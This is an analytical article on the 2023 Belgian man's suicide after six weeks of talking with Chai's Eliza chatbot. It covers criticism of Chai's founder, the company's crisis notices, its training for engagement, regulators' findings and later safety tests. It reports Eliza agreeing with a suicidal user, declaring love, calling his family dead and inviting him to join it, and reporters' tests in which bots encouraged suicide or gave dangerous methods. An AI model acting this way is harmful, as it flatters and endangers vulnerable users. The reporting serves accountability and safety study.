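# Criticism of William Beauchamp and Chai over the Belgian chatbot death

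## The death in Belgium and the dispute over its cause

On 28 March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza. The chatbot ran on Chai, a smartphone app made by Chai Research, a small Californian company led by its founder and chief executive, William Beauchamp. AI researchers, journalists and Belgian politicians soon criticised Beauchamp and the company. Much of their criticism depends on how the chatbot affected the man, and there is less public evidence about that than most retellings suggest.

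### Chai and companion chatbots

Beauchamp moved Chai from the United Kingdom to Palo Alto in 2022, according to a press release quoted in Simplify's *Chai Research*. Thomas Rialan co-founded the company. His name appears as "Rianlan" in Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), the article that brought the case to many English-speaking readers. Chai had a handful of employees at the time of the death, but Beauchamp told Vice that it had 5 million users. Rialan had told an interviewer in October 2022 that about 100,000 people used the app each day.

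A user of Chai either picks a ready-made persona, such as "your goth friend" or "possessive girlfriend", or builds one without programming. According to *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (Dewitte and De Ketelaere, 2023), the user fills in a name, an opening message, a "memory" of facts and attitudes that should persist between conversations, and a "prompt" that sets the scene. The app then appears to send these settings to a language model along with each message the user types, and the model writes the reply. Users can share their personas with everyone else on the platform. Eliza was the default persona. In March 2023 the app allowed 70 free messages a day and pressed users to subscribe for 14 euros a month.

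Companion chatbots are offered as a friend, partner or confidant rather than as a tool for tasks. In *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, Dewitte counts Chai, Replika, Character.ai and Snapchat's My AI among them. According to Psychiatric Times (2026), the term "chatbot companion" entered mainstream use with a 2023 Washington Post story. Chai did not market its app as a mental health service.

The persona Eliza shares its name with ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. The program had no knowledge of the world and turned users' words back on them, which 99% Invisible compares to a mirror. People nevertheless seemed to have meaningful conversations with it, which unsettled Weizenbaum. The ELIZA effect, the tendency to read understanding and emotion into a program's text, takes its name from that episode. Chai's software gave users far more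 to read understanding and emotion into, since a modern language model can produce declarations of love that the user never typed.

Some early reports misidentified the technology behind the chatbot. La Libre's article described a chatbot using "ChatGPT technology", and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 505* still lists an early Brussels Times headline that names ChatGPT. On 29 March The Brussels Times corrected its statement that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had developed the model. The model was GPT-J, which the group EleutherAI had released as an open-source alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3. Chai then fine-tuned it, training it further to change how it behaved. The error matters for assigning blame because OpenAI trained ChatGPT not to present itself as a being with feelings, while Chai had tuned its model to be more emotional.

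### What La Libre reported

The facts of the death come almost entirely from La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023). Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI specialist, put the newspaper in touch with the man's widow and her parents. The newspaper spent two hours with them and read the conversations stored on his computer and phone. It called him "Pierre" and his wife "Claire" to protect their two young children. Claire had been a widow for a few weeks and did not disclose the date of his death.

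Pierre worked as a researcher in the health sector and had started a doctorate with his employer's encouragement. Claire said the first signs of trouble appeared about two years before the interview. Disappointed by the results of his latest publication, he set the thesis aside and began to read about climate change with his usual thoroughness. He kept the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* within reach. The reading became an obsession, and he withdrew from his family. By Claire's account, he stopped believing that people could solve the problem and placed his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence. He also became very religious. La Libre reported that his anxiety began well before his conversations with Eliza.

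His conversations with Eliza took up his last six weeks. He told Claire that Eliza was a chatbot and that she need not worry, and at first she paid it little attention. Then he began typing more and more frantically, on two devices. She later compared Eliza to a drug that he took refuge in morning and evening and could no longer do without. She and her relatives read the conversations only after his death.

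The conversations started with overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and what new technology might do about both. La Libre found that the chatbot's replies almost systematically went along with Pierre's reasoning, never contradicted him and seemed to push him further into his worries. Some replies expressed attachment. In one message the chatbot wrote that he loved Eliza more than his wife, and in another that they would live together "as one person, in paradise". When he worried about what would become of his wife and children, it replied that they were dead. Claire said that the exchange at some point became mystical and that Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet and save humanity through artificial intelligence.

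La Libre printed the last exchange. The chatbot generated a question about why, if Pierre wanted to die, he had not done so sooner. Pierre mentioned an earlier time when he had been suicidal, after a Bible verse that he had taken for a sign from Eliza. The chatbot then generated a question about whether he still wanted to join it, and he answered that he did. The printed lines contain no attempt to dissuade him and no mention of anyone who could help. La Libre does not report how long before his death this exchange took place.

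Claire firmly concluded that her husband would still be alive without Eliza. La Libre added that a psychiatrist whom Pierre saw from time to time, and who was shocked by the news of his suicide, felt the same. Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* calls this person "the psychiatrist who treated her husband", which suggests a closer acquaintance with the case than La Libre's wording does. La Libre gives neither the psychiatrist's name nor any clinical reasons for the opinion.

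### The case for doubt

Tim Verheyden, who covers the effects of technology on society for the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, and the news magazine Knack had both heard about the case weeks before La Libre published it. Verheyden later explained why VRT had not run an interview with the widow. The journalists had first sent background questions to the intermediary, an AI expert whom the family had contacted. They asked about the company behind the chatbot and whether the man had had psychological problems before he found Eliza, might have been in a psychosis, or was taking psychotropic medication, which can itself affect behaviour. They were told that such questions were intrusive and sensational, and that the point was to start a debate about preventing another such case, not to examine the man's own. VRT decided not to take part in the interview because it would not get its answers, and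 by then it was no longer welcome.

Verheyden also objected that La Libre had published only a very small part of six weeks of conversation, and he argued that a direct link between the chatbot and the suicide was hard to prove on that basis. If anything, he said, the excerpt showed that the chatbot had not stopped the man, and he wondered whether one should expect that of software. He accepted that a chatbot could refer people to suicide prevention services and that this safeguard was missing, but he thought the story was a little too simple and was being pushed very hard.

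The objection is strong. A grieving family has every right to refuse questions about medication, but the refusal leaves the causal argument without evidence it needs. La Libre saw far more of the conversations than its readers did, so its description of them deserves weight, but it is one newspaper's description and other journalists had no way to check it.

La Libre's report partly answers Verheyden's questions. About a year before the interview, and long before he discovered the chatbot, Pierre went through a difficult period, and Claire urged him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him there or prescribe treatment and, as Claire recalled, told him he was "an original". De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) describes the same background more bluntly, as a history of psychological difficulties. Claire was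 thus alarmed enough to urge emergency care before Eliza played any part in his life, but the doctor who examined him did not find him ill enough to treat. Whatever changed in the following year, that year included his six weeks with Eliza. Any diagnosis by the psychiatrist he saw from time to time is not public.

*Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023) reports that De Ketelaere, who had read the logs, also suspected that a person had been amusing themselves at Pierre's expense through the chatbot. She pointed to exclamation marks, to phrases such as "Work sucks", and to Eliza's claim to remember earlier talks, which she called a lie because, she said, chatbots do not remember. Her theory was that developers had loaded the persona with extracts of real human dialogue. Nobody has produced evidence for this, though it is not absurd, since Chai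 let users shape personas and the app carried several user-made bots named Eliza besides the default. A model tuned on chat to sound emotional would write such phrases unaided. Her point about memory is weaker still, because the complaint she signed less than three weeks later describes Chai's bots as retaining what users had told them in earlier conversations.

### Three claims that the coverage ran together

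Accounts of the case tend to mix together the claims that the chatbot failed to help Pierre, that it encouraged him to die, and that he would have lived without it, although the evidence for each is different.

There is good evidence that the chatbot failed to help. In the printed exchange, it never tries to dissuade the user from suicide. De Ketelaere told Lovens that the conversation should have stopped or produced a warning as soon as suicide came up, but had continued as if nothing had happened. Even Verheyden conceded this. When De Standaard's journalists posed as a depressed user of the app that March, it also offered no helpline in response to talk of suicide. Chai added a crisis message only after the death.

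Whether the chatbot encouraged the suicide is harder to establish, and later accounts stated it with more certainty. La Libre wrote that Eliza "seemed" to push Pierre into his worries. De Standaard's article said that the chatbot seemed to encourage his idea of sacrificing himself, but its headline dropped the "seemed". The AI Incident Database states without qualification that the chatbot encouraged his suicide "to improve the health of the planet". Landymore's *Widow Says Man Died by Suicide After Talking to AI Chatbot* made the strongest claim, that Eliza repeatedly urged him to kill himself. The complaints to Belgian regulators repeat the claim based on press coverage. Dewitte and De Ketelaere write of a suicide "encouraged by the chatbot" and attach newspaper articles as their exhibit, and *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023) cites news reports for its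 statement that the interaction "contributed to a suicide". Later repetitions therefore add little to what La Libre found.

None of the messages La Libre printed instructs Pierre to end his life, and Claire said the idea of a sacrifice was his. But the messages present suicide as something he might have done earlier and as a way of joining Eliza. To a man who already believed that the chatbot might save the world, that was encouragement in any ordinary sense, whether or not the software had anything like an intention. The unpublished logs may contain worse. Pierre Dewitte, a legal researcher at KU Leuven, told the newspaper Le Soir that the conversation history included concrete exchanges about suicide. "Encouraged" is therefore a fair description of the excerpt, but the public cannot verify that the chatbot "repeatedly urged" him to kill himself.

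Nobody can know whether Pierre would have lived without Eliza. Claire, who knew him best, has no doubt that he would have. The psychiatrist, who had met him, reportedly agreed, which carries some weight. The timing is consistent with their view, since he died after about two years of anxiety and six weeks of growing absorption in the chatbot. So is the remark in the last exchange that tied an earlier suicidal episode to a supposed sign from Eliza. But the same facts could also mean that his condition was already getting worse and that the hours with the chatbot were a symptom of that. He had been isolated, obsessed and newly devout before he opened the app. Someone in that state might well take a Bible verse for a message, whatever the software produced.

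Earlier illness would not refute Claire's claim that Eliza made the difference, though, because a further influence can be decisive when someone is already close to suicide. The answers to VRT's questions could have helped in judging whether he would have died anyway. An untreated psychosis or a recent change of medication would make that more likely, and a long stable period before the six weeks would make it less likely. Without those answers, her belief is reasonable but unproven.

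There is no official finding on the cause of the death, and no inquest, prosecution or lawsuit by the family is publicly known. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) credits the lawyer Meetali Jain with the first wrongful-death cases against generative AI companies, but those cases are American and came later. Belgian authorities did open an investigation into Chai in July 2024 after a complaint by Dewitte, according to The Washington Post's *AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide* (2024), which mistakenly calls the dead man Dutch. The outcome is not publicly known.

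## Chai's answer and whether its safety measures worked

In their statements to Vice, Beauchamp and Rialan neither disputed La Libre's account nor accepted that the chatbot had caused the death. Beauchamp said the team had "worked around the clock" on a new feature since hearing of the suicide. He said the app would now show a text underneath whenever a user discussed something that might be unsafe, as Twitter and Instagram do. This message, which points the user to a helpline, was the company's main practical response to the death.

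Beauchamp also defended the product. He said that a company with millions of users sees "the entire spectrum of human behavior", and that Chai was working its hardest to minimise harm and to give people as much as it could from a model "that they can love". Some users had asked to marry the AI, and he called it a tragedy when people who formed such strong relationships experienced "something bad".

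The argument from numbers has some merit, because among 5 million users some will be suicidal whatever the app does, and one death cannot show that the app makes suicide more likely. But with that many users, Chai could also expect suicidal people to talk to its bots, and before the death it had given them no helpline. De Standaard's reporters found a filter for sexual material in the app, which users could switch off in the settings. So Chai already had a way to treat some conversations differently, and had not used it for suicide.

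Rialan said it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai had done all the optimisation towards being "more emotional, fun and engaging". The founders said they had fine-tuned the model over several rounds and used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that rewards a model for the kind of reply people prefer. Rialan's statement was fair to EleutherAI as the supplier, and it left Chai solely to blame for the chatbot's manner.

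It is not publicly known when Chai first heard of the death. Shortly before La Libre published its story, De Standaard sent Rialan a screenshot of a bot encouraging suicide. He replied that the bots were meant as friends, that Chai had never intended to hurt people and that a very small team was working hard to make the app safe. A few days later he sent back a screenshot of the new warning. The quick turnaround suggests that the missing safeguard had never been hard to build.

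### What journalists found when they tried the app

De Standaard tested the app before the fix. Its reporters posed as a depressed user and talked to Shirley, a persona they had created. Some replies tried to cheer them up, but later ones went from quitting a job to turning to crime, then to killing someone, and then to the user's own death. When the reporters asked whether they should kill themselves, the chatbot told them to go ahead if they wanted to die, and no warning appeared at any point in the conversation.

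The reporters' test shows that the model could start encouraging suicide within a short exchange, under a persona unrelated to Pierre. It cannot show what Eliza would have written to him, because the reporters steered the conversation by asking for suggestions.

Vice tested the app after Chai had announced the fix. Beauchamp had sent the reporters an image of the feature, in which a user asks a bot named Emiko what it thinks of suicide, the bot replies "It's pretty bad if you ask me", and a hotline appears. But when the reporters explicitly asked for help in dying, the app still gave them detailed and dangerous information. Vice does not report whether the crisis message appeared beneath those replies. Its article is also inconsistent about how hard the reporters had to push, describing "very little prompting" in one place and explicit requests in another.

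Chai built its safety message for people who ask a chatbot for help in dying, so the objection that testers obtained harmful text only by asking for it has little force here. Chatbot makers often raise this objection, and it has some force when the concern is a stranger misusing the system.

The news site Insider tried the app on 4 April 2023, about a week after La Libre's story, and saw warnings for about one in three of its prompts about suicide. These were all small, informal trials by reporters, and none gives a reliable failure rate for the whole app. Still, the two later trials point to separate faults. Insider found that the warning often did not appear, and Vice found that the model still gave dangerous replies after Chai had added the warning.

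### A message beneath a reply

Software checks the conversation for signs of danger and displays a fixed crisis notice if it finds any. The language model writes the chatbot's reply separately, so the notice does not change the reply. In Beauchamp's own example, the two happened to agree because Emiko disapproved of suicide. If the model instead tells the user to go ahead, the user sees the standard notice alongside a reply from a persona he may have confided in for weeks.

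The comparison with Twitter and Instagram fails here because those platforms put a helpline next to posts written by other people, while Chai's own model writes the dangerous messages. The company can therefore also prevent them by training the model differently, checking each reply before the user sees it, or switching to another model when suicide comes up.

Changing the reply can also cause problems. A filter that reacts to every mention of death will interrupt harmless stories, and a flat refusal may feel like a rejection to someone who has nobody else to talk to at the time. A helpline notice avoids both problems and, unlike a rewritten reply, directs the user to a person. A careful company would want both measures, but in the spring of 2023 Chai had announced only the notice.

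Both measures also depend on detecting the danger. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, language models currently miss cases of passive ideation, in which a person wishes to be dead without stating a plan. Catching more of these cases requires a company to analyse users' conversations closely and keep sensitive information about them, which conflicts with the principle of collecting as little data as possible. Pierre's talk of sacrificing himself so that Eliza would save humanity would be hard for any detector that looks for plain statements to catch.

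### The safety framework of June 2023

Less than three months after the story broke, Beauchamp and three colleagues published a fuller account of Chai's approach, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023). Its three principles are safe content, robustness, and the ability to trace what the system has done. It mentions neither the death nor the crisis message.

The most substantial measure Lu and colleagues describe is Chai's screening of new personas. Chai feeds each new persona thousands of stored conversations, samples its replies and runs an automatic classifier on them. If the classifier labels the replies unsafe, Chai discards the persona. This goes further than a notice because it acts on what the bots write. Lu and colleagues do not say when the screening began, so it is unclear whether Shirley had passed it. They also describe a base model trained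 to give safe responses, which Chai often retrained on recent conversations.

Lu and colleagues write that Chai stored every exchange on its own server and periodically reviewed conversations to catch unsafe behaviour early. If Chai also stored every exchange in early 2023, it held all of Pierre's conversations with Eliza. Neither founder discusses their contents in Vice's report.

The evidence that the framework worked is weak. Lu and colleagues compiled a dictionary of "not safe for work" words covering hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Their daily safety score is the share of all words in users' conversations that are in this dictionary, and a lower score is meant to indicate a safer app. The score fell after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023. From this they concluded that the model "is safe to be deployed in real-world settings".

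A count of words cannot support that conclusion. A reply that urges a user to ring a suicide helpline could make the score worse, while the message to Pierre about living together in paradise probably contains no word on the list. Lu and colleagues put the traffic at about 2 million conversations a day of some 500 words each, or roughly a billion words, so one man's conversation would barely change the average, however badly it went. The score may well show that the app became less explicit, but they did not measure whether it became safer for a suicidal user.

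Beauchamp discussed safety tests again in a January 2025 interview with Latent Space, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*. He preferred users' ratings to fixed tests and said that Chai's models soon mastered fixed tests. He said a safety test was no longer needed "within a month" because the team had addressed the issue by then. His examples concerned swearing and content unsuitable for families, and the Belgian death did not come up.

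Beauchamp said that people with eating disorders reported that the AI helped them, and that people with depression said it got them through "the rough patches". He also recalled that his own bots for news and recipes had found no audience, and that the first bot to hold users' attention, for about 20 minutes on average, was a therapist built by his sister. Some users may well have found comfort in the app, but these reports are anecdotes passed on by the man who sells it. They also make it harder to treat suicidal users as a rare result of the app having so many users, because Chai had known from the start that people came to its bots for something like therapy.

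### What Chai told the Australian regulator

The most detailed later information comes from Australia. On 16 October 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, required Chai and three competitors, Character.AI, Nomi and Chub AI, to answer questions about how they had protected children between July and September that year. It released the results on 24 March 2026, according to MLex's *AI chatbots fail to protect children from online harm, Australian regulator says* (2026).

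According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI did not direct users to support when they detected self-harm in prompts, but Character.AI did. Beauchamp had promised two and a half years earlier that Chai would do this. The findings do not mention the 2023 crisis message, so it is unclear whether Chai had withdrawn it or failed to report it.

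Chai's answers are hard to reconcile with the finding. The company said that it passed flagged messages to a different model. In one answer it said this model was trained to tell the user that the message was inappropriate, and in another that the model provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". It also said that it was "rolling out" a system to refuse and redirect such messages, and eSafety lists real-time redirection of prompts among the improvements that companies had made or planned since receiving the notices. Chai may have added the referral to help only after September. If the first description is accurate for that summer, the model told users who disclosed suicidal thoughts that their messages were inappropriate, which may be worse than no answer.

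The regulator also reported that Chai used no tools to filter prompts on 22% of its models. These were most likely audio models, which only read text aloud, so there was probably no large gap in filtering the chat itself. The percentage includes audio models, and eSafety's summary faults Chai's text, image and video models only for a failure to check outputs. That failure matters more. An outside partner hosted one of Chai's own models and checked what users typed, but not what the model wrote back. Chai said that on the models it hosted itself, it used a reward model, which scores possible replies, to keep out harmful ones.

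Chai reported 6.5 staff responsible for trust and safety, a figure that included contractors and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it. Character.AI reported 37, and Nomi and Chub AI reported none. Chai's 6.5 is a considerable share of its small workforce, but few people for an app that had 1.4 million daily users at the start of 2025. Over the three months, Chai confirmed 28 user reports about self-harm worldwide and 504 about pornography. The low number of self-harm reports is not very reassuring, because someone absorbed in a persona is unlikely to report it.

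All four companies told eSafety that they did not use sentiment analysis, software that judges whether a text expresses positive or negative feeling and can detect when a conversation is turning dark. Chai said that it deliberately avoided the method as "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and instead classified what the user was trying to achieve. This is a reasonable technical argument, because tragic stories are full of negative feeling and a detector that cannot distinguish an author from a person in despair would interrupt constantly. But not everyone used the app to write fiction. Beauchamp had described users who came to it with depression, and Pierre was also speaking for himself. Protecting such users depends on how well the classifier recognises intent, and Chai described the error rates of its tools only as high, medium or low.

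The company also said that its staff red-teamed each model before release by trying to provoke harmful replies, and that they regularly did the same with the whole platform. It said it retrained its classifiers when they succeeded. eSafety ran no technical tests to check any of this, so both the failings and the safeguards rest on what Chai told the regulator. The failings are more believable because a company has little reason to invent them.

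### Changes since the Australian notice

Chai told eSafety that from 8 March 2026 it no longer offered free access in Australia. People there can still download the app but must subscribe to chat. New Australian codes that took effect the next day require companion chatbots to keep sexually explicit and similar material from children and, according to eSafety's announcement of the findings, to provide crisis and mental health information. A subscription may keep some children out, which is why eSafety welcomed the change. It does not protect adults who subscribe, and Pierre was an adult in his thirties.

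Chai's claims about its safety measures have become more ambitious. In a February 2026 press release, Chai (2026) said its protocols reflected the EU AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, and aligned with guidelines from the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Months earlier, when eSafety asked which safety frameworks and testing techniques it had used that summer, Chai had reported only red-teaming.

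Chai disclosed in *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a PR Newswire press release written as an interview, that its app was going through Apple's App Store review in July 2026. The release gives no reason for the review and does not mention a removal. Apple routinely reviews new versions of apps, so the disclosure alone is not evidence of a sanction. Beauchamp called the new version the safest that Chai had ever released. He said the team had worked from nine in the morning to nine at night on a Saturday to ship "an entirely new AI governance system" as fast as possible.

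By November 2026, Chai described a different kind of safeguard from the one it had announced after the death. According to its *Safety Center*, the app scans every user message for self-harm content and then either refuses to reply or substitutes a safer answer. Users who express an intention to harm themselves also receive a notice with crisis services. Chai now checks ages through an outside firm, using a selfie or an identity document. *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* allows an operator to offer a companion chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing the production of suicide and self-harm content, and Chai's description closely follows that wording. If it works as described, the new protocol would fix the problem Vice found in 2023, when the chatbot's replies remained dangerous regardless of the text shown beneath them. The journalists' tests and the Australian findings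 all concern earlier versions of the app, so they cannot show how well the new protocol works.

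## The criticism of companion chatbot design

Chai's critics mostly objected to the parts of the chatbot's design that a crisis notice, which responds only to particular messages, leaves unchanged. They argued that the company had built software that told users it loved them, agreed with their beliefs and kept them talking, and had released it without finding out how it would affect someone in Pierre's condition. Dewitte complained that companies in this market ignore such risks until journalists or regulators press them, and then fix whatever attracted the attention. He cited Chai's crisis message as an example.

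### Claims of feelings and memory

Eliza's messages to Pierre expressed love and jealousy, which the software could not feel. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Vice that a language model generates plausible-sounding text from its training data and a prompt. It has no empathy and doesn't understand the language or the situation it is in, she said, but people are likely to find meaning in the text because it sounds plausible. She said that using such a program in sensitive situations means taking "unknown risks".

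Bender was talking about Koko, a mental health nonprofit that had used an AI chatbot as an "experiment" on people seeking counselling. Chai did not offer counselling, but her argument also applies to Chai, because using a chat app did not make Pierre any less vulnerable. Eliza carried a further risk because its messages included explicit claims of emotion, and the ELIZA effect occurs even with neutral text.

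Mieke De Ketelaere, who teaches the ethics and law of AI at Vlerick Business School, objected to bots that pose as people. She told Lovens that a bot will say it is tired or has had a busy day to seem human. This is a fair complaint about any product offered as a friend. Eliza also seemed more human because it appeared to remember earlier talks. A user has more reason to feel that a bot knows him when it can bring up what he told it last week.

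A label saying that Eliza was software would have done little for Pierre. He knew that already and had told his wife so.

### Agreement with the user

La Libre found that Eliza never contradicted Pierre. De Ketelaere said the chatbot told Pierre that he must separate his mind from his body, so it may have introduced new ideas as well as echoing his.

Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) links this kind of agreement to commercial design. Chatbots built for engagement often validate what users think, which is risky for people with severe psychiatric conditions, and few mental health professionals help develop them. Psychiatrists cited in ICT&health's *Psychiatrists* call this validation "algorithmic flattery" and base their warning on cases in which chatbots contributed to psychosis, suicidal crises, eating disorders or belief in conspiracy theories.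 These cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Agreement is not always harmful, since someone in distress often needs a listener more than a critic and would soon stop using a bot that disputed every gloomy thought. Pierre's fear of climate change had a basis in fact, but his idea that his death might lead an AI to save humanity did not. A chatbot can take a fear seriously without endorsing what the user proposes to do about it, but by La Libre's account, Eliza did not make that distinction.

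### The theory that people were behind Eliza

De Ketelaere suspected that somebody was toying with Pierre through the chatbot, and she explained why by describing the people who built bots for Chai. She had followed their online discussions and found a community that seemed to be there for fun, including a developer who called himself "Pervert Bully". "We are in the dark web," she told Lovens. She conceded that these developers could not type replies in real time and could only load the bots with human dialogue beforehand.

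People can reach dark web sites only with special software. Chai was in Google's and Apple's app stores, rated for users over 17, as Dewitte and De Ketelaere themselves noted in their complaint a few weeks later. That is arguably worse, because a vulnerable person could come across the app without looking for anything hidden.

Chai's own research offers a simpler explanation for lines such as "Oh, God no…", which De Ketelaere found too human for a chatbot. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), which Beauchamp and Rialan co-authored, reports that Chai fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature because training on standard conversations had made its replies "bland and uninteresting". Characters in novels exclaim and grumble about work, and a model trained on their dialogue will do the same even if no prankster is involved.

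It seems much more likely that the model generated the lines itself than that a few malicious developers were to blame. If so, every persona that ran on the model could produce them, and Chai could not have fixed the problem just by expelling developers.

De Ketelaere had a stronger case when she rejected a common defence of chatbots, that users manipulate them with trick questions. She said that developers use this argument to protect themselves and that, to her knowledge, chatbots manipulate users. A group of Belgian academics also warned of manipulative AI in an open letter that spring. Manipulation usually implies an intention, which software may not have, but a company can choose replies for their effect on what users do next, as Chai did.

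### Training for long conversations

L. M. Sacasas, who writes about technology and culture, argued that people treat machines as human because they do not want to be alone. In a newsletter quoted by Vice, Sacasas wrote that the new chatbots "appear to be finely calibrated to exploit this core human desire". Sacasas was writing about chatbots in general and gave no evidence of calibration, but Irvine and colleagues describe in detail how Chai calibrated its chatbots.

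Irvine and colleagues adapted OpenAI's version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid contractors ranked replies to make a model more helpful, honest and harmless. Chai had a different aim, and they write that the critical property to optimise in social chatbots is "their level of engagement and entertainment". They also replaced the contractors' rankings with signals from people's ordinary use of the app, which were much cheaper to collect.

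The main signal was whether the user kept talking. In each stored conversation, Chai labelled the last reply, or the last few, as failures and all earlier replies as successes. It also counted a reply as a failure if the user had pressed the button to replace it with a different one. The company used 50 million partial conversations to train a small reward model to estimate how likely a reply was to succeed, given the conversation so far. When a user sent a message, the chatbot generated four possible replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

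Chai tested this on its users with A/B tests, which assign people at random to different versions of a product. One 30-day test compared three reward models with a version that had none, measuring retention, the share of new users still using the app after a given time.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
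| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30% gain would raise retention from, say, 10% of users to 13%. The margin of error on the retention figures is about 4.5 points either way. The paper's abstract reports conversations "up to 70%" longer and a retention gain of over 30%, and attributes the retention gain to the longer conversations. But the largest overall increase in length that Irvine and colleagues describe in detail is 54%, partly from switching to a different chatbot model. The 30% gain in retention accompanied conversations that were only 17% longer.

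Chai therefore did train for engagement, and the training worked. Dewitte goes further, arguing that business models like Chai's aim at emotional engagement "and hence dependency". The table only partly supports the link from engagement to dependency. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, while avoiding replies that users disliked kept many more of them. People also return to things they enjoy, so retention alone does not show that users are dependent.

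More dangerously, the signal does not measure whether a reply helps or harms the user. Chai's method labels a reply a failure if it ends the conversation by persuading someone to close the app and talk to his wife, and a success if it keeps a frightened man typing through the night. A reply that contradicts him also counts as a failure if it annoys him into asking for another. This does not show that the reward model learned to isolate or flatter people, which Irvine and colleagues did not check. They measured conversation length, retention, replaced replies and star ratings, but not users' moods or safety. It is also not publicly known whether a reward model chose the replies that Pierre received.

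Chai gave its bot developers a similar incentive. According to Dewitte and De Ketelaere, it published a ranking of the most popular bots, based on user engagement and average conversation length. Dewitte argued that the company was shifting some of the safety work onto independent developers while rewarding them for engagement. A developer whose bot urged unhappy users to seek help elsewhere could expect it to fall in the ranking.

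### Release without psychological tests

De Ketelaere said that engineers, racing their competitors, had put chatbots on the internet without first studying their effects on users. She contrasted this with drug companies, which must test a new treatment for side effects before selling it. She wanted European law to place chatbots in a stricter risk class.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect. A medicine has a stated purpose and a dose, while a companion chatbot is closer to a game or a novel, and novels are not tested in clinical trials. But a chatbot, unlike a novel, responds to its user, and Chai was already running something very like a trial. It randomly assigned thousands of people to different versions of a chatbot and measured their retention over a month. It could also have asked some of them how they were sleeping, or whether they were seeing less of their friends.

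Counting deaths would not have worked because suicides are too rare. At roughly the world average rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a group of 10,000 users would on average have about 0.1 suicides in 30 days. A useful test has to measure earlier signs of harm or how the chatbot responds to someone in crisis.

Mindy Nunez Duffourc, F. Gerrik Verhees and Stephen Gilbert have since made a more specific proposal than De Ketelaere's. They want companies to assess the risks of AI characters before putting them on the market, according to Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility*. They also recommend simple, open tools for testing chatbots continuously (TU Dresden, 2025). Continuous testing suits chatbots better than a single trial because companies keep changing their models.

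Outsiders can run such tests without a company's help. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) compared two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, with four general chatbots. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's media and technology regulator, the IMDA, and one works for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. They created six fictional users, including a teenage girl, a middle-aged man and an elderly widow. Each had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan. A language model played these users in 960 conversations of 20 turns each, and a second model marked the chatbots' replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or drawing the user away from other people.

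The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general chatbots. The apps often behaved worse when users were at higher risk. Replika's average rose from 6.0 with users who had suicidal thoughts to 18.0 with users who had a plan, while the average for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 3.0 to 1.3. The companion apps also did far less to refer users to crisis help.

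Character.AI, like Chai, lets users create personas, and Liao and colleagues tested three of them. At least five harmful behaviours appeared in 85% of conversations with a "Best Friend", 87% with a "Bully Cheerleader" and 92.5% with a "Therapist". The friendly persona was hardly safer than the hostile one, which is further reason to doubt De Ketelaere's focus on malicious bot builders.

The results fit the critics' case, but they do not prove that companion design causes the harm. Elon Musk's general chatbot, Grok 4.3, averaged 12.0 harmful behaviours, as many as Replika, while the other three general chatbots averaged under three. Grok correctly recognised 85% of the crises and still gave harmful replies, so recognising danger, which Bender thought language models could not do, is not enough to make a chatbot safe. The companion apps may simply run on weaker models, and Liao and colleagues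 write that their data cannot separate the effects of training, instructions and product design.

The study has other limits. The users were simulated, a model did the scoring, and six experts reviewed the definitions but not the individual verdicts. Twenty turns are far too few to show how six weeks of conversation affect someone. The study did not test Chai, the app Pierre used, so it is evidence about Chai's competitors in 2026 and only indirect evidence about Chai.

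### Comfort and dependence

Dewitte told Le Soir that the case showed "an extremely strong emotional dependence", to the point of leading Pierre to suicide. The dependence is well supported, but the claim that it led to his suicide goes beyond the evidence. Claire, quoted in CARE's *Belgian man's suicide attributed to AI chatbot* (2023), described how the dependence began. Her husband was so isolated in his anxiety that the chatbot came as "a breath of fresh air", and it answered all his questions and became his confidante. By her account, he was lonely before he found Eliza, and it helped him, at least at first.

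Defenders of companion chatbots can point out that many lonely people have nobody to talk to at night, so the alternative to a chatbot may be no conversation at all. Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026) accept that well-designed chatbots could make emotional support available to more people. By Chai's own figures, users at least liked the replies, giving 84% of those they rated the top score of four stars. Beauchamp has also passed on reports from users with depression who said the app helped them.

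None of this shows that Chai made people less lonely. A user may give four stars to a reply that flatters him, and Bockting and colleagues describe what good design could achieve. A better study would give some lonely people a companion chatbot and others none, and follow both groups for months. Tech Policy Press' *Against the corporate capture of human connection* also argues that technology companies are wrong to treat loneliness as a problem for them to solve with artificial friends.

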